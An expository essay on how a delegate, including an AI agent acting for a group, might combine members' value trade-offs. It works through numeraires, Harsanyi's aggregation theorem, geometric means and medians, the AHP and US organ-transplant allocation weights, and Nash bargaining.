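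Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998), in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, measure this effect by multiplying the mean of people's rates by the mean of their inverse rates. The product is 1 if everyone has the same rate and higher otherwise. It is about 4.5 for Ana and Ben, and 22 for Brekke's survey. Medin and colleagues apply the measure to seven surveys about environmental changes and again find that a project's value could depend greatly on the numeraire.

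A member who puts zero weight on relief also distorts the plain mean. Suppose Dan joins Ana and Ben, and his function is just *h*. He would give up any amount of relief for a little more habitat, so his exchange rate is infinite, which makes the plain mean infinite too. If we add the functions with equal weights instead, the total is 6*h* + 5*r* and the group's rate is 1.2. A delegate should therefore collect its members' utility functions rather than only their rates, or at least decide how to weight the rates before averaging them.

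Brekke argues that money and environmental quality are equally natural numeraires, so neither the usual method nor the alternative is biased compared with a correct one. Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, sees one advantage in money. If a project's total benefit in money is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers, and money is easier to transfer between people than health is. But this advantage doesn't help Ana and Ben choose between habitat and relief, because they share both, so the group can't compensate Ben with relief that Ana doesn't also get.

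Hammitt also shows that the choice of numeraire can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one group of people would pay $50,000 for an extra year of life and another group of the same size would pay $200,000. One policy gives the first group three extra years, and a second policy with the same cost gives the second group one. The second policy ranks higher if benefits are measured in money ($200,000 against $150,000), but the first ranks higher if they are measured in years of life.

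Once the group has chosen a welfare function, the choice of numeraire stops mattering, because the averaging weights adjust to it. Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, made this point in reply to Brekke, but added that the weights depend on how much an extra unit of money is worth to society in each person's hands, which nobody can observe. The group therefore doesn't have to solve the numeraire problem separately from the problem of the weights, as long as it doesn't let its choice of numeraire determine the weights.

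### Rates that change with holdings

Ana's and Ben's rates have been constant so far, but most people would give up less for another unit of habitat if they already had plenty. We can represent this with logarithms. Let Ana's function be 0.8 ln *h* + 0.2 ln *r* and Ben's be 0.2 ln *h* + 0.8 ln *r*, where the coefficients are the shares of value each places on the two goods.

In a logarithmic function, the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the amount already there. For small increases, Ana's utility rises by 0.8/*h* per unit of habitat and 0.2/*r* per unit of relief. Her exchange rate is the ratio of the two, 4*r*/*h*, and Ben's is *r*/(4*h*). With equal weights, the group's function is ln *h* + ln *r* and its rate is *r*/*h*.

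If the community has as much habitat as relief, the three rates are 4, 1/4 and 1, as before. If it has four times as much habitat as relief, the rates fall to 1, 1/16 and 1/4. A delegate that still used the old group rate of 1 would be willing to give up four times as much relief for extra habitat as that habitat is now worth to the group.

The rate can also change a lot within one deal. Suppose the community has 10 units of each good, and outsiders sell habitat for 0.8 units of relief per unit. The group's rate starts at 1, so a small purchase makes the group better off, but a large enough one makes it worse off. The group ranks outcomes by the product of *h* and *r*, because ln *h* + ln *r* is the logarithm of that product.

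| Units of habitat bought | Habitat | Relief | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 11.25 | 9 | 101.25 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 8 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

The best amount to buy is 1.25 units, and buying more than 2.5 is worse than buying nothing. The exchange rate of 1 is right only for small trades near the current holdings. For larger trades, the delegate needs the group's whole utility function.

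Choosing a common unit is still a problem when returns diminish. In an example with three people and utilities of this kind, Caradonna and Raines show that the only common units that work at all levels of holdings change each good by a fixed percentage. A 1% increase in both goods adds about 0.01 to both Ana's and Ben's utility, so using it as the unit gives them equal weights. But a 1% increase in relief alone adds 0.002 to Ana's utility and 0.008 to Ben's. With this as the unit, Ana's weight has to be four times Ben's, and the group's rate is 2.125*r*/*h*.

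#### When the averaging weights change too

With these logarithmic functions, the averaging weights stay at 0.2 and 0.8 however much of each good the community has, so the delegate only needs to update Ana's and Ben's rates. This is specific to the example. Suppose returns diminish for Ana but not for Ben, so that her function is 4 ln *h* + ln *r* and his is *h* + 4*r*. If the community has equal amounts of both goods, Ana's rate is always 4 and Ben's is always 1/4, but the group's rate depends on how large those amounts are.

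| Units of each good | Utility Ana gets from a little more relief, per unit | Same for Ben | Ana's averaging weight | Group's exchange rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The plain mean of Ana's and Ben's rates is right in the first row, where a little more relief happens to be worth the same to both of them. As the community gets richer in both goods, further gains matter less to Ana, so she has less influence on the group's rate. Whether her utility function should curve this way depends partly on her attitude to risk. A delegate that tracked only Ana's and Ben's rates would see no reason to change the group's rate.

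Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, give a more general formula that also covers groups that care about inequality. For a small change, they multiply three numbers for each person and add up the results. The three numbers are how much the group's welfare rises with the person's well-being, how much the person's well-being rises with the numeraire, and how much of the numeraire the change is worth to the person. In Harsanyi's theorem, the first number is the person's weight and stays fixed, but the second can change with the person's circumstances.

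They also show that if people have their own separate holdings, fixed weights on the amounts people would pay can lead a group to favor a change and then favor reversing it. Suppose one person has 2 units of money and 2 of health, another has 10 of money and 1 of health, and both rank their situations by multiplying the two numbers. If they swap holdings, the first person's product rises from 4 to 10, and they would pay up to 6 units of money for the swap. The second person's product falls from 10 to 4, and they would need 3 more units of money to be as well off as before. With equal weights, the group favors the swap because 6 is more than 3. After the swap, the two people's positions are reversed, so the group favors swapping back by the same calculation.

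The gain is larger than the loss, so a group that adds up the amounts approves the swap. The two people are then in each other's position, so the group approves swapping back for the same reason. Giving one of them 1.5 times the other's weight wouldn't prevent this. A group that adds up the two people's utilities avoids the problem, because the total is 14 before and after the swap.

Ana and Ben share the same habitat and relief, so they can't swap in this way. But a delegate for a group whose members also have private holdings, such as money or time, would have to watch for these cycles.

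### Averaged trade-offs in heart transplantation

Who should get a donor heart depends on how we trade off several goals, such as adding years of life and giving disadvantaged patients a fair chance. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about these trade-offs, averaged the results, and trained an algorithm to allocate hearts accordingly.

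In their survey, people compared the overall results of two heart allocation systems, rather than choosing which of two patients should get a heart. They compared the systems on six objectives, each of which the researchers had put on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, one system might save more people on the waiting list but give fewer transplants to patients from poor communities. Respondents could also say that a pair was too close to call.

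The researchers assumed that each person's utility is linear, meaning it is the sum of the six scores, each multiplied by a coefficient. Each answer ruled out some sets of coefficients, and the algorithm chose further questions to narrow down the rest, which took about 40 comparisons per person on average. They assumed linearity partly for a practical reason. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility can have any shape in which a higher score is never worse, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

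The 26 people who finished the survey came from academic communities. More than half had doctorates, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The averages exclude another 22 people who dropped out. We can therefore infer little from the averages about what patients, donors or the general public would want.

#### How well linear utilities predict

After the main survey, each person made ten more comparisons between random pairs. The linear functions predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% if we leave out the pairs that people found too close to call. Most of the errors were small. Accuracy rises to 93.6% if we also count a prediction as correct when the function favours the wrong option by no more than 0.1.

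Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could do better than the linear functions, since the models aren't restricted to a linear formula. For the 13 people who had explained some of their answers in words, the linear functions got 82.3% right and the best language model method got 79.2%. This is some evidence against strongly diminishing returns, but the language models may have been worse at predicting people.

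The study therefore tests whether each person has a stable ranking of sure outcomes that a linear function can describe. None of the comparisons involved gambles, so the study doesn't test the independence axiom and can't show whether the linear functions are also vNM functions.

The study also doesn't test Harsanyi's premises about the group. It never observes the 26 people choosing together, and it uses the average of their functions as the group's function from the start. This average automatically respects unanimity about sure outcomes, because an option that scores higher on everyone's function also scores higher on average. The researchers note that preferences could be combined in other ways.

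#### Two ways to scale the coefficients

The researchers had to put everyone's coefficients on the same scale before averaging them, and they used two normalisations. One makes each person's coefficients add up to 1. The other makes their squares add up to 1, so that the coefficients form a vector of length 1. Both describe the same individual preferences, but they can give different averages.

Suppose there are only two objectives. One person cares only about the first, and another cares about both equally.

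| | First person | Second person | Mean | Ratio of the two coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficients add up to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 3 |
| Vector has length 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.85, 0.35) | 2.4 |

The group's exchange rate for the first objective is therefore 3 or about 2.4, depending on the normalisation. A plain mean of the two people's rates would be infinite. Making the vectors the same length gives more influence to people who care about many things. With six objectives, the coefficients of someone who cares equally about all of them add up to about 2.45, compared with 1 for someone who cares about only one.

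If everyone's coefficients add up to 1, there is a common unit, because moving from 0 to 1 on every objective at once adds 1 to everyone's utility. If everyone's vector has length 1 instead, there usually isn't a common unit. For example, suppose there are two objectives and three people with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A change that adds 1 to the first two people's utilities then adds about 1.41 to the third person's. With 26 people and six objectives, vectors of length 1 are very unlikely to have a common unit.

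But even coefficients that add up to 1 depend on the range that each objective's scale covers. If we halve the range of the second objective, the second person's coefficients become 0.5 and 0.25, which we have to rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. The means are then 5/6 and 1/6. In terms of the original ranges, the group's exchange rate falls from 3 to 2.5, although neither person's preferences have changed.

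The study's formula for the group's utility averages vectors of length 1, but the coefficients Zilberstein and colleagues report add up to 1. They acknowledge that the group has to fix one normalisation and could use either. They don't report how much the choice would change the policy.

#### What the averages did to the policy

The researchers trained their policy on data from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. They compared it with the current US system and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life.

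| Objective | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation | Current system | Most life-years rule | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplants within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
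| Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Group's utility | – | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The mean coefficients imply that the group would give up about 0.76 (0.28/0.37) of the full range of life-years for the full range of waiting-list survival. This rate is a weighted mean of the respondents' rates. As in the formula for Ana and Ben, people who care more about the numeraire, which here is life-years, get more weight.

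People vary widely around these averages. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation of the coefficient is larger than its mean. Since no coefficient can be negative, a few people must care about these patients much more than average, while most care less.

The trained policy does better than the current system on every objective except distance. It reaches 95% of the utility of an ideal allocation that knows in advance which hearts and patients will arrive, compared with 66% for the current system. But this utility is calculated with the same averaged function that the policy was trained to maximise, so the score shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't show whether the respondents would agree with the result.

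The simple rule, which only maximises life-years, achieves 92% of the available improvement over the current system without using anyone's trade-offs. The averaged coefficients make the most difference for disadvantaged patients. Compared with the simple rule, the trained policy gives up about 0.1 life-years per heart and raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for patients who are hard to match. These patients' priority is also the most sensitive to how the researchers averaged the coefficients, because the respondents who care most about them are a minority.

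## Geometric means and medians of exchange rates

The geometric mean of exchange rates, unlike the plain mean, doesn't depend on the numeraire. To take the geometric mean of *n* rates, we multiply them and take the *n*th root. With relief as the numeraire, Ana's and Ben's rates for habitat are 4 and 1/4, so the geometric mean is √(4 × 1/4) = 1. With habitat as the numeraire, their rates for relief are 1/4 and 4, and the geometric mean is again 1, so the delegate gets the same rate between habitat and relief either way.

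Geometric means also stay consistent when there are more than two values. If we multiply the mean rate between habitat and relief by the mean rate between relief and clean water, we get the mean rate between habitat and clean water. As with consistent currency rates, nobody can use a cycle of trades at these rates to leave the delegate with a net loss.

János Aczél and Thomas Saaty proved in 1983 that only the geometric mean satisfies a short list of conditions. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, name three of them:

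- Unanimity: if everyone gives the same rate, the group adopts it.
- Homogeneity: if everyone judges one ratio to be *t* times as large as another, so does the group.
- Reciprocity: swapping the numeraire turns the group's rate into its reciprocal.

The proof also needs separability, which means roughly that each person's rate contributes to the result independently of the others' rates. Without reciprocity, a family of averages would qualify. We get these by raising each rate to some power *p*, taking the plain mean, and then taking the *p*th root. The plain mean is the case *p* = 1, which gives Ana and Ben a rate of 2.125. Swapping the numeraire has the same effect as changing *p* to −*p*, which in this case gives 0.47. The geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0, so it's the only member of the family that doesn't change when the numeraire is swapped.

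### Two values

If there are only two values and utilities are linear, Harsanyi's theorem gives almost no reason to prefer one average to another. Ana and Ben agree about a deal only if its exchange rate for habitat is below 1/4 or above 4, so a group whose own rate is between 1/4 and 4 agrees with them whenever they agree with each other. The geometric mean is in this range, and so is the plain mean with either numeraire.

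### A deal that everyone wants

The geometric mean can fail with three values. Suppose the community also cares about clean water, and we list each person's coefficients in the order relief, habitat, clean water. Ana's are now (1, 4, 1) and Ben's are (1, 1, 4), so the geometric means are (1, 2, 2). Outsiders offer one unit of habitat and one unit of clean water for 4.5 units of relief.

| | Relief (−4.5) | Habitat (+1) | Clean water (+1) | Total |
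| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | −4.5 | +4 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Ben | −4.5 | +1 | +4 | +0.5 |
| Geometric mean | −4.5 | +2 | +2 | −0.5 |

Ana and Ben both want the deal, but a delegate that uses the geometric means turns it down. If the outsiders offered the reverse deal, the delegate would accept it, and Ana and Ben would both be worse off. Neither deal involves a gamble, so a critic who objects only to following the members' agreement about gambles can't use that objection to defend the delegate's choices.

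Ana and Ben disagree about habitat and about water, but they agree that the package is worth 5 units of relief. The geometric mean of 4 and 1 is only 2, so the delegate values each good at 2 units and the package at 4. Aczél and Saaty's unanimity condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when people give the same rate for the same pair of values, and Ana and Ben never do.

Giving one of them more weight doesn't solve the problem. If Ana has three quarters of the weight in the geometric mean, the group's rates are about 2.83 for habitat and 1.41 for water, so the package is worth 4.24. It is worth 5 only if one person has all the weight.

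### The cone

Harsanyi's theorem implies that if a group respects unanimity, its vector of coefficients lies in the cone of its members' vectors (all their weighted sums with weights of zero or more). Only the ratios within a vector matter, so we can scale each vector so that its coefficient for relief is 1 and plot the other two coefficients. Ana is at (4, 1) and Ben at (1, 4), and the cone appears as the line segment between them.

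The two rates add up to 5 everywhere on that segment. The plain mean, (2.5, 2.5), is on it, but the geometric mean, (2, 2), isn't. With more members, the segment usually becomes a polygon.

If the group's point is outside, a line separates it from all the members' points, and that line describes a deal that every member wants and the group refuses. In the example, the line where the two rates add up to 4.5 separates (2, 2) from the segment. The corresponding deal is to give up 4.5 units of relief for the package. With only two values, we plot a single rate, so the cone is the range from the lowest rate to the highest.

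Other rules have the same problem as the geometric mean. Suppose a delegate sets its rate for each pair of values using only the members' rates for that pair. If its rates must also be consistent with each other and change smoothly as the members' rates change, it must use a weighted geometric mean. With three values, every such mean breaks unanimity unless one member dictates.

A delegate can avoid both this and the numeraire problem if it lets the third value affect the rate between the first two. For example, it could scale each person's function so that the coefficients multiply to 1, and then add the functions. Ana's and Ben's coefficients already have equal products, so the group's vector is (2, 5, 5), and habitat and water are each worth 2.5 units of relief. The result doesn't depend on the numeraire or on the units. But if Ben came to value water at 1 instead of 4, the group's rate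 for habitat would fall to about 2.16, even though neither person's rate for habitat had changed. The rule also fails if anyone puts zero weight on a value, and many other normalisations are possible.

### Medians

A median is harder to distort than a mean. Dan cares only about habitat, so his infinite rate makes both the plain and geometric means infinite, but the median of his rate, Ana's 4 and Ben's 1/4 is 4. Dan also couldn't raise the median by exaggerating his rate. But a minority may have no influence on the median. If two people have a rate of 4 and a third has a rate of 1/4, the median is 4, as it would be without the third person.

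With three values, a delegate who uses median rates still accepts any deal that makes everyone better off. Suppose the group has an odd number of members and the delegate uses the median rates for habitat and water, both priced in relief. For each of these two rates, most members are at or below the median. Any two majorities share at least one member, so someone is at or below the median on both. That person values any package of habitat and water no more than the delegate does, so if everyone wants to buy a package, the delegate does too. Similar reasoning covers the other kinds of deal.

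With four values there are three rates, and three majorities needn't have a member in common. Suppose the members' vectors are (1, 9, 1, 1), (1, 1, 9, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 9), and outsiders offer one unit of each of the last three values for 5 units of the first. Every member gains −5 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 6. But the median vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the deal scores −5 + 3 = −2. Every member has a 9, but the 9s don't affect the median because no two members assign a 9 to the same value. Changing the numeraire makes no difference, because the median rate between any two of these values is 1.

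Medians can also be inconsistent with each other, even with three values. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). The median rate between the first and second values is 1, and so is the median rate between the second and third. But the median member would give up as many as 2 units of the first value for a unit of the third. A delegate that followed all three medians could give up 1.9 units of the first value for a unit of the third, then trade that for a unit of the second, and that for a unit of the first. It would end up with 0.9 fewer units of the first value and no more of the others. As with plain means, measuring every value against one numeraire avoids this cycle but makes the result depend on which value is chosen.

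### A dispute in decision analysis

Saaty also developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method for turning pairwise comparisons into priorities. People compare two criteria at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other. Someone might say that safety is twice as important as cost, and cost three times as important as speed. If they also say that safety is six times as important as speed, their judgments are consistent, and the priorities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They then compare the options in the same way under each criterion. An option's overall score is the average of its scores under the criteria, weighted by the criteria's priorities.

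When several people took part, the most common practice was to take the geometric mean of their judgments for each pair. Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, gave counterexamples in which taking the geometric mean violates the Pareto condition. Forman and Peniwati built a simpler one, with two options and three equally important criteria. The first three columns below show how many times better the first option is than the second. For the second criterion, I've used the same numbers as for the first but made a different person the outlier.

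| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | First option's overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.26 |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 99 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| Person 3 | 99 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean | 2.91 | 2.91 | 1/9 | 0.53 |

The two options' scores add up to 1, so all three people prefer the second option, but the group prefers the first. Changing one person's judgment from 9 to 99 barely changes that person's own score, but it more than doubles the geometric mean.

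Ramanathan and Ganesh preferred to calculate each person's overall scores first and then take a weighted arithmetic mean across people. This method satisfied every axiom they tested except the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The result is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with each person's utilities scaled to add up to 1 across the options. Adding an option changes that scale, much as adding an offer did under the menu rule.

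They also proposed finding the weights by having the members rate their own and each other's importance. Suppose Ana thinks the weights should be 0.7 for her and 0.3 for Ben, and Ben thinks they should be 0.4 and 0.6. The method uses the weights that stay the same when we use them to average these two opinions, which are 4/7 for Ana and 3/7 for Ben. Forman and Peniwati object that the method assumes each member should have as much say over the weights as over the decision itself. The method also gives members a reason to rate themselves highly.

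Van den Honert and Lootsma (1997), in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, defended the geometric mean. They traced the violation of the Pareto condition to how the method represents a group decision, questioned whether the condition was a legitimate requirement, and proposed a geometric procedure that satisfies all the axioms.

In the multiplicative AHP, an option's score is the product across the criteria instead of the sum. If we multiply along the rows of the table, Person 1 still prefers the second option (1/36), but the other two now prefer the first (5.5), so the group has no unanimous preference to violate. This avoids the violation by changing what we take the members to prefer, so it doesn't help a delegate for Ana and Ben, whose utilities are sums and who both want the habitat and the water.

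#### One unit or separate individuals

Forman and Peniwati think both sides can be right, depending on the group. Sometimes the members are willing, or obliged, to give up their own preferences for the good of an organisation. The group then becomes a "new individual", and Forman and Peniwati recommend combining the members' judgments pair by pair with the geometric mean. They consider the Pareto condition irrelevant here, since the members' separate rankings no longer matter. If the members act in their own right and have different values, the delegate should average their overall scores for whole options, and either an arithmetic or a geometric mean will respect unanimity.

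Their guarantee doesn't extend to exchange rates. If the community has 10 units of each of the three values, the deal raises both Ana's and Ben's utility from 60 to 60.5, so any average of their utilities rises. But the community's utility, when calculated with the geometric means of their coefficients, falls from 50 to 49.5.

The guarantee also doesn't cover gambles if the delegate uses the geometric mean, which favours equal outcomes just as a sum of square roots does. If a coin flip gives one member a utility of 16 and the other 1, the geometric mean is 4 whoever wins. The group therefore prefers a sure 5 each, although both members prefer the flip, which gives each an expected utility of 8.5.

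The description of separate individuals fits a delegate's members much better. Ana and Ben didn't give up their values when they appointed someone to act on them. They could agree to act as one, as the directors of a charity might, but the delegate shouldn't assume they have just because it makes the averaging easier.

Pooling judgments makes more sense when the members are estimating the same fact. If Ana thinks a wetland would support twice as many birds as a meadow, and Ben thinks eight times as many, the geometric mean of 4 is a reasonable estimate. The delegate can use that estimate to predict what each project would achieve, and still add Ana's and Ben's utilities to decide how much those results are worth.

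### Priorities for transplant patients

In the US, the AHP has helped set the trade-offs between patients who need a transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the allocation rules, introduced a system called continuous distribution for lungs in March 2023. Each patient gets a score out of 100 for each organ offer, and an attribute's weight is the most points a patient can get for that attribute. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate between full marks on one attribute and full marks on the other.

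OPTN (2021) describes how the lung committee used the results of a public AHP exercise from 2020. The last column below gives the revised weights in the *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

| Attribute | AHP exercise | Committee's weight | Revised weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
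| Survival on the waiting list | About 25% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | About 25% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ | About 12% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement (distance) | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The committee mostly followed the exercise, but it gave past donors less than half the weight that participants did. Full marks for being under 18 are worth 4 times as much as full marks for having donated, instead of about 1.7 times. The committee explained that a higher weight would have taken points from other attributes and that past donors very rarely need a lung. Their rarity means the weight seldom matters, but it isn't a reason to think such a donor has a weaker claim.

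The committee also used simulations, which showed that children's transplant rates hardly changed once the weight for being under 18 went above 20%. This supports an objection by Zilberstein and colleagues, who surveyed people about the results of heart allocation. They argue that asking which patient attributes matter most confuses means with ends. Someone who wants children to get more transplants can't tell from their own values how many points that would take.

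The later revision came from the network's board rather than an AHP exercise. HRSA had found that more organs were going to patients out of ranked order since the lung policy began, and the board voted in November 2025 to give more weight to short distances. The other weights all fell by the same proportion, so the exchange rates between them didn't change. But full marks for waiting-list survival are now worth about 1.6 times as much as full marks for distance, down from 2.5 times. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply. Patients and transplant professionals objected in public comments that the board had overruled the lung committee, which they said was unanimously opposed.

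The network ran similar exercises for other organs. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports on 431 participants who compared pairs of attributes on a scale from 1 to 9. About 65% of them worked at transplant hospitals, so the report also includes results that give six groups of participants equal weight.

The heart exercise received 702 responses, according to Messick (2024) in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*. Medical urgency got a weight of 37.4%, being under 18 got 23.7% and having donated an organ got 14.1%. All five groups of participants ranked the attributes in the same order, and their weights for urgency ranged only from 36.5% to 37.9%. The groups agree so closely that the choice of mean hardly affects their combined results, though individuals within a group may differ much more.

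Participants in these exercises are closer to advisers than to a delegate's members. They say how the system should treat patients, and the committee remains responsible for the weights. The heart weights aren't in use. In *Modernization in Action* (2025), HRSA announced a pause in all new policy work on continuous distribution so that the network could first deal with organs allocated out of order.

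## What the theorem permits a delegate to do

A transplant committee can treat public weights as advice because it has its own authority to set the rules. Ana and Ben's delegate has only the authority they give it. If they haven't told it how to trade habitat against relief, it might try to justify a rate with Harsanyi's theorem:

1. Ana's and Ben's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms.
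2. The delegate's choices for them should satisfy the same axioms.
3. The delegate should respect their unanimous preferences.
4. So it should maximise some weighted sum of their utilities.
5. So its exchange rate should be some weighted average of theirs.
6. So it may pick a weighted average of their rates and trade at it.

If everyone agrees on the probabilities, steps 4 and 5 follow from the premises, but step 6 doesn't. Suppose a will leaves a house to one of two children but doesn't name the child. The executor knows one of them has to get the house, but that doesn't entitle the executor to choose which.

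The range of choices is wide. With a weight of 1,000 for Ana and 1 for Ben, the delegate's rate is about 3.99, so it would give up 3.9 units of relief for a unit of habitat. Ana gains 0.1 from that deal and Ben loses 14.6. This delegate satisfies premises 2 and 3 as well as any other, so the premises can't show that either it or a delegate with equal weights is the right one.

Hänni lists an AI agent acting for a collection of humans among the theorem's possible applications, but warns that it isn't obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies to quite a few items on the list. Hänni also suspects that the Pareto condition is acceptable only when people's preferences concern their own welfare. That would exclude Ana and Ben, who care about habitat and animals. But a delegate has even less reason than a government to override values that everyone it acts for shares, so premise 3 seems safe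 here.

### An AI that serves everyone

In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen (2013) applies the argument to an AI that acts for all of humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the expected utility axioms, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that everyone prefers some option C to another option D.

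These assumptions imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but prefers C to D. If we mix A with a tiny chance of C, and B with the same chance of D, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI does too. This holds however tiny the chance is, so by continuity the AI can't prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it can't prefer A to B either.

Mennen concludes that any method other than adding up weighted utilities could lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone, so people who dislike adding utilities should come to accept it. In particular, someone who wants the AI to value equality for its own sake has to accept that it might go against everyone's preferences.

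One of several objections in the comments on the post is that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Mennen then added this assumption to the post. If the AI instead counted whoever was alive when it started, people could gain influence by having children who shared their values, or by killing people who didn't.

Another commenter asked how likely a unanimously bad choice is, and why avoiding it should matter more than avoiding the bad results of adding utilities. The reply was that if an AI could make such a choice, its designers would be tempted to add a rule requiring it to do whatever is best for everyone. It's hard to deny that this would be an improvement, but an AI with only that rule added would no longer satisfy the axioms.

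A third objection concerns utility monsters, people who get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing total utility would give them everything. Multiplying the monster's utility by a small number avoids this, but the theorem doesn't determine the number, so whoever picks it must first decide how much the monster should get.

A commenter pointed out that an AI could pass the test by following a single person, and Mennen agreed that being a weighted sum is "not a strong enough requirement to rule out all bad aggregations." So even if Mennen's argument succeeds, it stops at step 4.

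### Bargaining over each deal

Ana and Ben might prefer a delegate that works out what they would agree to if they bargained. This may not look like a real alternative to maximising a weighted sum, because any efficient (Pareto-optimal) bargain does that for some choice of weights.

To see why, we can plot each possible deal as a point, with Ana's gain on one axis and Ben's on the other. If the delegate can randomize between deals, the points form a convex region, and an efficient deal lies on its edge. We can draw a straight line through that point with the whole region on one side. The line's slope gives weights for which no available deal has a higher weighted sum. Diffractor notes in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that we can therefore work out from the outcome alone how much each person counted.

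Weights that we recover after a decision didn't produce it. A commenter on Mennen's post compares claiming that they did to saying that every computation that outputs an integer greater than 1 is really multiplying prime numbers. The recovered weights can also change from one set of deals to the next.

An example is Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the members' gains over having no deal. Let *u*(A) be Ana's gain and *u*(B) be Ben's, neither of which can be negative.

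| Efficient deals | Nash's rule: Ana, Ben | Weights that fit this choice | Fixed equal weights: Ana, Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *u*(A) + *u*(B) = 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 and 1 | All efficient deals tie |
| *u*(A) + 2*u*(B) = 2 | 1, 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 2, 0 |

In the second row, Ana's gain is 2 − 2*u*(B), so the product is 2*u*(B) − 2*u*(B)², which is highest when *u*(B) is 0.5. A delegate with fixed equal weights would give Ana everything, because each unit Ben gains reduces her gain by two.

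With weights of 1 and 2, the group's function is (4*h* + *r*) + 2(*h* + 4*r*) = 6*h* + 9*r*. So the exchange rate that fits Nash's rule falls from 1 in the first row to 0.67 in the second, even though Ana and Ben have not changed their minds about habitat. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of similar rules that calculate new weights for each outcome.

Nash's rule violates premise 2, specifically the independence axiom, because it ranks a coin flip between the wetland and the sanctuary above either project.

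Peitler (2023) shows in *Rational Bargaining* that this happens even when both people gain from every deal. Suppose each person can gain at most 1, and no deal gives both of them more than 0.2. If the delegate can't randomise, Nash's rule selects the two deals that give one person 1 and the other 0.2. If the delegate can randomise, the rule selects only a coin flip between those deals, which gives each person an expected gain of 0.6.

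Peitler thinks an arbitrator can be fair without the coin, by giving everyone's interests equal consideration. He notes that the American Arbitration Association, which promises fair decisions, reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. This shows that a respected institution doesn't always divide things evenly between the two sides. But arbitrators usually have to decide who is right, and neither Ana nor Ben is in the wrong.

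### A series of deals

Nash's rule violates an axiom, but its main drawback for a delegate that makes many deals is more concrete. Suppose Ana and Ben face both sets of deals, one after the other.

| Method | Ana's total gain | Ben's total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash's rule for each set separately | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Fixed weights of 1 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

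With fixed weights, Ana does better than under Nash's rule and Ben does just as well. If she then gave up 0.1 of her gain from the second set, he would get another 0.05, and both would be better off than under Nash's rule. For the same gain to Ben, Ana gives up half as much in the first set as in the second, so his gains should come from the first. A delegate that splits each set separately can't use this difference.

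The loss comes from bargaining again each time, not from bargaining itself. If we apply Nash's rule once to both sets together, it selects the same gains as the fixed weights do, 2 and 1.

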